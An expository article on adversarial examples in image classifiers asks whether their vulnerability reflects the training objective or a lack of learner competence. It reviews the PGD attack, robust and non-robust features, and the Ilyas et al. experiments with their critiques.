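# Are Adversarial Examples a Specification Problem or a Lack of Competence?

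## What does it mean to call adversarial vulnerability a specification problem?

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would judge it the same as before, but a trained machine-learning model now gives the wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described such inputs for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list, have been the main test case ever since. Their failures are puzzling because the same models label new photographs accurately, yet mislabel altered copies that no one can tell from the originals.

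To call adversarial vulnerability a specification problem is to say that the model has learned what its training rewarded, and that the training rewarded, or at least allowed, something people did not want. The other broad type of explanation is that the model has not learned its task well enough, and a better learner would not make the mistake. The cause is still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues for superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

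### A panda, slightly changed

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, labelled it "panda". The researchers then changed every number in the image by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, raising or lowering each one according to which would push the network towards error. The new picture looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon". Lecture slides by Patterson, *Adversarial Examples (In 15 minutes or less)*, put the network's confidence at 58% for the panda and 99% for the gibbon.

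Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is a mistake. If every change to an image is smaller than the sensor's precision, the original and the changed image are the same measurement, and it is not rational to classify them differently.

Researchers set by convention how much an attacker may change an image. They fix a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure it with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures their overall size. Budgets in the two norms can allow very different changes. In CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 values in all. With those values scaled to run from 0 to 1, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs,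 Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values, but none by more than about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 budget would let the attacker move six values from one end of the range to the other if the rest stayed the same.

Neither norm measures what a person sees. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that changing one corner pixel and changing every pixel by the same amount have equal ℓ∞ norm, though the two changes look different to a person. The allowed change can also be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey. It would be odd to fault a classifier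 for failing on such an image.

### How an attacker finds the change

Training a network means computing how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is, varies with the network's internal parameters, and then adjusting the parameters to bring the loss down. An attacker holds the parameters still and adjusts the pixels to push the loss up. The panda took a single step of this kind, the "fast gradient sign method". The standard attack today, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller ones:

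1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value raises the loss.
3. Move the image a small distance α that way. For an ℓ∞ budget, every value moves by α, up or down.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, pull the image back inside. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of the original; for ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε.
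5. Go back to step 2.

In symbols, for the ℓ∞ case, with Π for the pull-back, θ for the network's parameters and y for the correct label:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, and trained against attacks of seven steps of size 2. Seven such steps could move a pixel value by 14, so the pull-back is needed to keep it within 8 of its original value. A targeted attack works the same way, except that the attacker picks a wrong class and takes steps that lower the loss for that class.

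PGD finds a damaging perturbation but doesn't guarantee that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is the main reason for trusting it. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

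An attacker without access to a model's gradients can build an adversarial example on another model and hope that it fools the target model too. An example transfers when it succeeds against a separately trained model. Nakkiran measures transfer by training a new network for the same task and counting how often it predicts the class that the attacker aimed for on the original network. Goodfellow and colleagues thought transfer was the most intriguing aspect of adversarial examples, because networks with different architectures or separate training data often misclassify the same altered image and often give it the same wrong label.

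### Two objectives

Standard training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on unaltered examples:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data distribution D, the notional source of all the labelled images the model might be given. In practice, training minimises the average over only a finite sample from D.

Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss within the budget:

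minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the learner starts with the inner part of the formula by running PGD against the current network. It then carries out the outer part by updating the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels.

The two formulas differ by one "max", which changes what a low loss guarantees. If the adversarial loss is close to zero, then almost no image has a perturbation within the budget that fools the model. Mądry and colleagues valued the formulation for this guarantee. A standard loss of zero determines how the model behaves on images drawn from D, but not on images that differ very slightly from them.

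### What researchers blamed before 2019

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable and yet dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A random draw would almost never hit one, but there would be one next to every point. Tanay and Griffin asked why a network would learn such a strange rule.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to linearity. If a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by 10.5, though no single pixel has visibly changed. Deep networks are not linear overall, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy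 to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes the networks vulnerable in the same way. Tanay and Griffin objected that the original score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio between score and shift stays the same. When they enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbation that fooled a linear classifier remained just as visible as before. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported that a network's function bends more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one, which is the reverse of what local linearity implies.

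Tanay and Griffin explained adversarial examples by boundary tilting. Real images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt far along a direction of little variation and still misclassify few images, but the tilt brings it very close to the data. In their example, the variance along one direction is a millionth of the variance along the other, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. They attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents in the training sample, and recommended more regularisation, which penalises needlessly complex solutions.

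Other explanations drew on high-dimensional geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which a model must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near any given equator, so even a small cap of errors around a pole is close to nearly every point on the sphere. They proved that, for any model, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the model's accuracy on that sphere, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is roughly 0.10, while two random points on the same sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.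 Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, stressed that if natural images fill only a thin sheet within a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off the sheet, and a boundary that classifies points on the sheet correctly may misclassify points right beside it.

Most of these accounts locate the fault in the model. Its parts are too linear, it has overfitted, or, on the spheres dataset, it still makes a few errors. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the only way to make a model more robust on that dataset is to reduce its errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, described the outlook behind such work as one in which robustness "might just be a matter of getting better, 'bug-free' models".

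### A test with a perfect learner

Goodfellow and colleagues, however, noted in passing that nothing in ordinary supervised training requires a model to withstand adversarial examples. This suggests that a vulnerable model may have met an objective that left out something people wanted, rather than failed to meet its objective. A thought experiment can distinguish the two cases.

Adversarial vulnerability is a **specification problem** if the objective, here the standard loss, rewards or permits it. This means that a model that minimised the objective perfectly would still be vulnerable within the budget, or that nothing in the objective rules this out. Such a model would be trained with unlimited examples from D, a network large enough to represent any function, and no failures of optimisation. If it would not be vulnerable, the vulnerability is a **competence deficit**, which more data,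 capacity or compute, or better optimisation, would overcome under the same objective.

"Competence" here means competence at the stated objective. In everyday speech, it is fair to call any model that labels a panda a gibbon incompetent at recognising animals, but that usage makes every failure a failure of competence and so settles the question by definition. Overfitting still counts as a lack of competence under the narrower definition, because the objective is the average over D and the learner uses the finite sample only to estimate it.

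Tanay and Griffin came close to proposing the same test for linear classifiers. They distinguished adversarial examples that affect even optimal classifiers, where reducing the vulnerability would lower accuracy, from those that affect only suboptimal classifiers, where another classifier would be at least as accurate and harder to fool.

### Three ways the objective can stand to robustness

A "yes" answer to the perfect-learner test covers two different situations. Suppose, in a toy case, that every photograph of a cat or a dog carries two clues to its label, the animal's shape and a texture so faint that a perturbation within the budget can swap the cat's texture for the dog's.

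**The standard objective can penalize robustness.** Suppose shape gives the right label for 95% of images and texture gives it for all of them. The perfect learner relies on texture and scores 100%, but an attacker can then make it fail on every image. A model that relied on shape would withstand the attack, but it would be wrong 5% of the time, so the standard objective ranks it lower. Shape and texture are both useful features, meaning functions of the input that correlate with the correct label. Shape is a robust feature because its correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, and texture is non-robust because its correlation does not. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real image datasets contain useful non-robust features and that models rely on them.

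**The standard objective does not favor robust models over fragile ones.** If shape and texture each predict the label perfectly, a model that relies on either one reaches the lowest possible loss. Which one it relies on then depends on the network's design, its random starting point, and the order of the examples. Models can also tie when they agree on every image D can produce and disagree only on altered images nearby. There is ample room for such images around the thin sheet that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe. A learner that minimizes the objective perfectly could therefore be either robust or fragile.

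**The objective favours robustness, but the learner does not achieve it.** Suppose shape always predicts the label, while texture matches it by coincidence in a few thousand training images and does no better than chance elsewhere. A learner that relies on texture will make errors on new images. The perfect learner ignores texture and is robust. The concentric spheres are another example, because a model that makes no errors on the spheres has no adversarial examples on them.

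Ilyas and colleagues observe that a classification loss makes "no distinction" between robust and non-robust features. Such a loss can still work against robustness, because it rewards a fragile feature whenever that feature adds accuracy. Whether real datasets resemble the toy case with 95% or the one with the tie is an empirical question.

Nobody can build the perfect learner, so the evidence has to come from the direction in which real ones move as they improve. The possibilities differ in what they predict:

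| | Objective opposes robustness | Objective is indifferent | Objective favours robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data, same objective | Vulnerability persists and may grow as the model learns fragile features better | No fixed trend | Vulnerability falls along with test error |
| Larger models, same objective | No cure | Depends on which solutions the larger design leans towards | Vulnerability falls, given enough data |
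| Objective changed to the adversarial loss | Robustness rises, at a lasting cost in standard accuracy | Robustness rises, with no lasting cost | Helps at first; a better standard learner catches up |
| Transfer between models | High, even across designs, and towards the same wrong class | High only where models share the same leanings | Low where the errors are quirks of one model |

Each of these signs can mislead. A larger model trained on the same small dataset may overfit more, so if increasing model size alone doesn't help, that is only weak evidence against the competence reading. The test has to increase the training data along with model size.

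A loss of accuracy under adversarial training needs similarly careful interpretation. Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification is inherently harder because a boundary that stays clear of the whole region around each training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. A small network may therefore lose accuracy because it lacks the capacity to be both accurate and robust. That would be a competence deficit under the robust objective, and little evidence about the standard one. Only a loss that remains as data and capacity grow is a sign that accuracy and robustness really conflict.

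Transfer is probably the easiest evidence to read too much into. High transfer does count against the idea that each network has its own quirks, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it this way against explanations from overfitting, which give no reason for several overfitted networks to agree on the same wrong label. But their own explanation also predicts transfer. If all networks trained by current methods end up resembling the same linear classifier, they will share its weaknesses, whether or not those weaknesses correspond to anything useful in the data. Low transfer is more informative, at least about the particular examples tested, because it suggests that they are adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one trained model and carry no information about D.

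Whether a feature counts as robust can also depend on the dataset and on how much the attacker may change each pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a texture of strength 0.02 is fragile if the attacker may change each value by 8/255 (about 0.031), which is enough to reverse the texture. If the limit is 2/255 (about 0.008), more than half of the texture survives and it counts as robust.

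## Can a model learn from perturbations that people cannot see?

Ilyas and colleagues looked for useful non-robust features in real datasets by training networks on photographs that appear mislabeled. For example, a photograph of a cat is labeled "deer", and the only thing in it related to deer is a perturbation too small to notice. Networks trained only on such images still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. This result is the main evidence for the claim that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, and most of the debate since has been about what else could produce the same accuracy.

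### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In a task with two classes, the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that its average over the data distribution D is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

A feature is **useful** if, for some ρ above zero,

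E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The left-hand side is the average, over images, of the feature's value times the image's label. It is positive when f tends to be high for the positive class and low for the negative class. If it is negative, −f is a useful feature instead.

A feature is **robustly useful** if, for some γ above zero,

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here the average is taken after an attacker has changed each image, within the budget, to make the feature point as far as possible towards the wrong class. A **useful non-robust feature** has a usefulness clearly above zero, but its average after the attack is negative, so it then points more strongly to the wrong class than to the right one.

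For linear features, which multiply each pixel value by a fixed weight and add up the results, the attacked average has a simple form. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that it equals the feature's usefulness minus a penalty. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the penalty is ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the images along the feature's direction in pixel space:

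robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε/σ

Suppose ε is 0.5 and two patterns each have a usefulness of 0.5. Images vary a lot along the coarse pattern, with σ = 5, so its robust usefulness is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Images vary little along the faint pattern, with σ = 0.5, so its robust usefulness is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Only the coarse pattern is robust, although both predict the label equally well on unaltered images.

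The faint pattern resembles the low-variation directions that Tanay and Griffin blamed on overfitting, except that it really does predict the label.

### Why standard training treats the two patterns alike

In this framework a classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

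The right-hand side depends on each feature only through its weight and its usefulness. One unit of weight on either the coarse pattern or the faint pattern lowers the loss by 0.5. Practical losses are more complicated, because the best weight for one feature depends on the others, but they are also averages over unaltered images.

For a classifier with a single, positively weighted feature, the adversarial loss depends on the feature's robust usefulness instead of its usefulness. Each unit of weight on the coarse pattern now lowers the loss by 0.4, while each unit on the faint pattern raises it by 0.5, so the learner gets a lower loss by dropping the faint pattern.

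This is only algebra, and it leaves open whether photographs contain any faint patterns that predict what is in them.

### Building a dataset that looks mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They used the following procedure:

1. Train a network, a ResNet-50, on the original training set in the standard way.
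2. Pick a target class t for each training image. For the dataset D_rand, draw t at random from all the classes. For D_det, follow a fixed rule: t is the next class on the list, and the last class wraps round to the first.
3. Run PGD to lower the network's loss for class t. On CIFAR-10 this took 100 steps of length 0.1 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On restricted ImageNet the budget was 3.
4. Discard the original label and store the perturbed image with the label t.
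5. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs, again in the standard way.
6. Test the new network on the original test images, with no perturbations and with correct labels.

If PGD spread a change with an L2 norm of 0.5 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value would change by about 0.009 on a scale of 0 to 1, or a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

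| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also stayed well above that level on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected to check whether models fit the original too closely. The network trained on D_rand scored 55% on it, and the one trained on D_det scored 44%.

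Engstrom and colleagues explain why these scores count against the idea that adversarial examples are only bugs. Suppose the first network puts a large weight on a feature unrelated to the classes of new images. An attacker can easily fool the network by slightly changing that feature, and a second network trained on the results will learn to rely on it too. But the second network will then do no better than chance on ordinary test images. If it does well, it must have learned something that holds for images neither network saw in training.

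### Why the fixed rule is the harder test

In D_rand, the label is unrelated to what a person sees in the image. Labels are drawn at random from all ten classes, so about one image in ten keeps its correct label. Visible shapes barely help a model predict these labels, so training does little to make the model use them.

In D_det, visible shapes predict the assigned labels very well, but those labels are wrong. In CIFAR-10's usual order, every picture of a cat is labelled "deer" and every picture of a truck "airplane". A network that learned these labels from shapes would label cats as deer and get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. To score well on those images, it has to rely on the perturbations, even though shape looks easier to learn from.

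To measure how far the network followed each rule, Ilyas and colleagues tested it again with the test labels shifted in the same way as the training labels. The network trained on D_det agreed with the true labels on 43.7% of test images and with the shifted labels on 16.2%. It learned more from the perturbations than from the visible shapes, though on the remaining 40% of images its answer matched neither label.

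They then rebuilt D_det with an adversarially trained network in step 1. Such a network relies less on fragile features, so PGD has fewer of them to manipulate. The new network's predictions matched the true labels on only 5.8% of the test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. This control makes it hard to attribute the original result to a general effect of training on wrongly labelled images. When the perturbations contain few predictive fragile features, the new network learns the visible rule.

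In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) repeated the experiment with other networks, on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They drew random targets only from the nine wrong classes, so every image had a wrong label.

| Test accuracy after training on perturbed images | ℓ2, random targets | ℓ2, fixed rule | ℓ∞, random targets | ℓ∞, fixed rule |
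|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

With the fixed rule and ℓ2 perturbations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.8%, very close to the original 43.7%. The fixed rule was harder than random targets in every case, and on MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations the network did no better than guessing. Kumano and colleagues also tried perturbations that change only a few pixels. On CIFAR-10 these gave 54.9% with random targets but 16.8% with the fixed rule. The strength of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the dataset, the type of perturbation and how the targets are chosen.

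D_det is good evidence that useful fragile features exist and that a network can classify with them, but much weaker evidence about how heavily an ordinary network relies on them. Engstrom and colleagues take it to show that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones in natural settings. But PGD makes the fragile features stronger than they are in nature. For example, if a faint pattern has a usefulness of 0.5 and a σ of 0.25, an attacker who uses the whole budget of 0.5 on it shifts it by two standard deviations towards the target class. Its average agreement with the new labels is then −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, three times its agreement with the true labels in ordinary photographs. A network may well rely on the pattern more than on robust features at that strength, but give it much less weight at its natural strength.

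### Transfer between architectures

Ilyas and colleagues explain why adversarial examples transfer between models by arguing that non-robust features are part of the data. If so, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a feature in one network should reverse it in the others. They note that earlier work found a large overlap between the directions in which different models are vulnerable, and they suggest that these directions correspond to non-robust features the models share.

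If this account is right, architectures that are better at picking up the features a ResNet-50 uses should learn more from its perturbations, and the same perturbations should fool them more often. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a D_det built with a ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on ordinary test images. They then trained the same five architectures on the original data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that had learned more from D_det were also easier to fool. The pattern held when the researchers counted only cases in which the network gave the specific wrong answer the attacker had aimed for.

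At the other extreme, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues added his dataset to their plot and reported that it fell on the same trend line.

The comparison covers only five architectures and one source network. Networks that resemble a ResNet-50 would probably both learn more from its perturbations and share more of its weaknesses, whatever the reason for the resemblance. One possible reason is the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. But linearity does not predict that training on the shared weaknesses would help a network classify ordinary photographs, which is the part of the result that favours the feature account.

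### Do visible features leak into the perturbations?

A perturbation too small to change what people see can still strengthen a robust feature slightly. If PGD pushes a picture towards "cat", it may add a faint trace of a cat's shape as well as fragile cat features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked how much of the accuracy could come from such traces.

He took a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10 and extracted its ten features, one for each class. Because the features are linear, he could prove that they were robust to ℓ2 perturbations of 0.25 instead of relying on an attack to test them. He then trained a new linear classifier that could use only those ten features. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test images when trained on D_rand and 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on D_det.

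Goh describes the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%", but 88% is the accuracy on restricted ImageNet. He tested on CIFAR-10, where the corresponding figure is 63.3%. Since guessing yields 10%, the robust features account for about 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance. This is a lower bound, because a non-linear classifier might extract more from robust features. The control by Ilyas and colleagues also suggests that robust features explain some of the accuracy. When they built D_rand with an adversarially trained network, a new network still reached 25.2%.

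Engstrom and colleagues accept the point about D_rand and say they designed D_det partly because of it. They explain the difference between the two with a single feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. The attacker can change this feature by at most 0.1, so it is robust. The assigned label is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog".

With random labels, there are four equally common cases:

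| Picture | Assigned label | Feature after the attack | Feature × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat (+1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog (−1) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Cat (+1) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog (−1) | −1.1 | 1.1 |

The attack raises the average in the last column from 0 to 0.1. The feature's sign still matches only half of the training labels, but the slight correlation is enough for a linear learner to give the feature a positive weight. Any positive weight classifies every ordinary picture correctly, so in this toy case, leakage of a perfectly robust feature raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Test accuracy on D_rand is therefore a poor measure of how much predictive information the fragile features contain.

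With the fixed rule, only the two middle cases occur: cats labeled "dog", with a feature value of 0.9, and dogs labeled "cat", with a value of −0.9. The average is −0.9, so the learner gives the feature a negative weight and gets every ordinary picture wrong. An attack of 0.1 is too small to close this gap. Leakage can only reduce the penalty a little, which fits Goh's 6.81%. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on D_det.

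His objection holds for D_rand, so the lower figures from D_det, rather than the 63.3% and 87.9%, should be used to estimate what fragile features can do alone.

### Features that are fragile by contamination

In his other comment, which concerns the definitions, Goh measured how useful and robust a set of linear features was for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Each feature is a direction in which the images vary. The fine-grained features were less robust than the coarse ones, but also less useful. None was both clearly useful and fragile, so he tried to construct features that were both by combining the ones he had.

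One way to get a useful but fragile pattern is to add up many weak ones. Suppose a thousand fragile patterns each have a usefulness of only 0.03 and vary independently of one another within each class. Their rescaled sum is still fragile but has a usefulness of about 0.69, because the small correlations add up while much of the noise cancels. Goh considers this construction closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

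The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, the coarse pattern from before has a usefulness of 0.5 and σ = 5. We can add 20 times as much of a pattern that is unrelated to the label and barely varies across images (σ = 0.1). The mixture's usefulness is only slightly lower, at about 0.46. But an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change the useless part, which lowers the robust usefulness to about 0.46 − 1.86 = −1.40. Although the mixture is formally a useful non-robust feature, the part that predicts the label is robust, and a better learner would remove the rest. If all non-robust features were of this kind, adversarial vulnerability would look much more like a competence deficit.

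Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows such features but argue that D_det rules them out as an explanation of the results. When PGD attacks a network that uses the mixture, it changes almost only the useless part, so the coarse pattern still matches the original class. A new network trained on these images learns to associate the useless pattern with the assigned label and the coarse pattern with the opposite class. On ordinary images the useless pattern is noise and the coarse pattern misleads the network, so it should score no better than chance, but the network trained on D_det scored 43.7%.

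This reply assumes that the new network can weigh the two parts separately. If its design led it to learn the same mixture as a single unit, the mixture would match the assigned labels in training, because the attack pushed it that way. It would also be right more often than not on ordinary images, because it contains the coarse pattern. This possibility isn't far-fetched, since Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, cited by Kumano and colleagues, argued that networks may entangle robust and non-robust features. Networks of different architectures also learned from D_det, which supports the reply, because they would all have to learn the same unnecessary mixture. But these were all image classifiers, and they may share some tendencies.

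Goh was surprised that D_det could separate the two constructions, and he called finding a definition that separates them an open problem. His criticism of the existing definition is correct, and Ilyas and colleagues concede it in their paper. The criticism weakens the experimental case only if networks share a tendency to learn each such mixture as a single feature.

### Is the second network just copying the first?

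Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that this kind of learning does not require the perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images, kept the 18,768 it got wrong, and labelled each unaltered image with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

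Wallace interpreted this as distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a trained one from its outputs. In a variant of the experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels correctly classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits, and 94.5% after he adjusted the brightness and contrast statistics of the clothing images to match those of the digits. On his reading, training on adversarial examples is a special case of distillation, in which the second network recovers part of the first network's knowledge from the dataset.

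Engstrom and colleagues answer that this is close to their own view. The second network can have a different architecture, so it cannot be copying the first one's weights. It must be learning to use the same features, which helps on new images only if those features are useful. They interpret Wallace's experiment similarly. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a frog. A new network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

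Examples that agree with the first network's answers may not be enough to reproduce it. A linear classifier has few parameters, so a modest number of its answers can determine it almost completely. A deep network is far more flexible, and earlier researchers failed to reconstruct one from its answers to random noise. Nakkiran's adversarial examples also agree with the first network's answers, yet a new network trained on them doesn't reproduce the first network's behaviour. Calling the process distillation therefore doesn't explain why learning succeeds with PGD perturbations and fails with Nakkiran's.

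The experiments also differ in how the labels are chosen. In Wallace's, the first network chooses them, and a wrong label may carry information about the visible picture, such as its green background. In D_det, a fixed rule determines the label before the attack begins, so the label contains no information from the first network. A network that learned only from the visible pictures would predict the wrong classes. Anything the second network learns about the true classes must therefore come from the altered pixels.

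Wallace is right, though, that success in learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of fragile features, and that the first network is the source of what the second one learns. In his smallest example, he scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels and trained a small network to fit them. A second network trained on the first one's adversarial examples then labelled 23 of the 32 points correctly. Random labels have no real pattern, so the second network had recovered what the first had memorised. The result for photographs is stronger evidence of a real pattern because the test images are new to both networks.

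### Why it works, in theory

Kumano and colleagues gave the first mathematical explanation of learning from perturbations. They considered a network with one hidden layer that sorts inputs into two classes. An earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that this network separates the classes with a flat boundary if it is trained long enough and the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the pixel values of any two are almost uncorrelated. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is a weighted sum of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

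An attacker who wants to cross the boundary with the smallest change moves along that direction, so the perturbation is also a weighted sum of the training images. It is a faint picture of one class minus the other, though it looks like noise to a person.

The central step is easiest to see if all the weights are equal. The learner then just adds up its training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Let u be the direction of the attack, scaled to length 1, and let t be the assigned label, +1 or −1. The perturbed image is x + ε·t·u, and its contribution to the sum is

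t · (x + ε·t·u) = t·x + ε·u

because t² = 1. The label cancels out of the second term, so every perturbation pushes the learner in the same direction u, whichever class the attacker aimed for. With random labels, the first terms have random signs and largely cancel. For 50,000 images, what is left of them is comparable to the contribution of about √50,000 ≈ 224 images, while the perturbations add up 50,000 times. A perturbation can be very faint and still dominate.

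With a flipped label, t = −y, the first terms no longer cancel. Their average is −m, where m is the average of y·x over the training images and points along u. The total per image is then

(ε − ‖m‖) · u

and the second learner is right only if ε is larger than ‖m‖, the length of m. By Goh's formula, this is also the condition for the linear feature along u to be non-robust, as its robust usefulness is (‖m‖ − ε)/σ. In this simple setting, the fixed rule works if and only if the feature is fragile. Random labels can work in either case, as in the example of the cats and dogs.

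The theorem covers less than the experiments. Kumano and colleagues prove that when the second network is trained on perturbed natural images with random labels, it agrees with the first on most inputs. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. They treat flipped labels only in an appendix, where they also assume that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. The main result therefore explains D_rand, the dataset on which leakage is a problem. They do not consider whether the features in the perturbations are robust or non-robust.

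The theorem also assumes that training images are nearly orthogonal to one another, which photographs are not, and it allows only perturbations that shrink as the number of training images grows. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes both restrictions by assuming instead that the hidden layer is very wide. In a wide enough network, training barely changes which hidden units respond to a given input, so the mathematics is tractable.

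| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Size of perturbation | Very small for large datasets | Any |
| Attack | Computed from the decision boundary | One ordinary gradient step |
| Training time | Unlimited | Any |
| Width of the hidden layer | Any | Very large |

The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder that matters less as the number of pixels grows. Images similar to the one under attack have more influence on the sum. Each of the two networks is approximated by a function. The second network gives the same answer as the first for any input that is far enough from the boundaries of both functions and that both functions put in the same class. More pixels always make the distance requirements easier to meet. Larger perturbations, more training images and longer training help only up to a point.

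The required width grows at least with the square of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, that square is more than nine million, before other factors. Much narrower networks may be enough in practice, as about 100 hidden units were enough on artificial data with 100 dimensions.

Both theories prove that the second network agrees with the first, which is close to what Wallace meant by distillation. They do not require the first network to have learned anything true. In one experiment, Kumano and colleagues trained the first network on random inputs with random labels, then added its perturbations to fresh random noise. A second network trained only on the perturbed noise gave up to 99% of the original inputs their random labels, against about 50% when the noise had no perturbations, so the perturbations carried information about the labels the first network had memorised. The theories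 therefore support Wallace's account of how information passes between the networks, but the evidence that this information is about the world is accuracy on new images.

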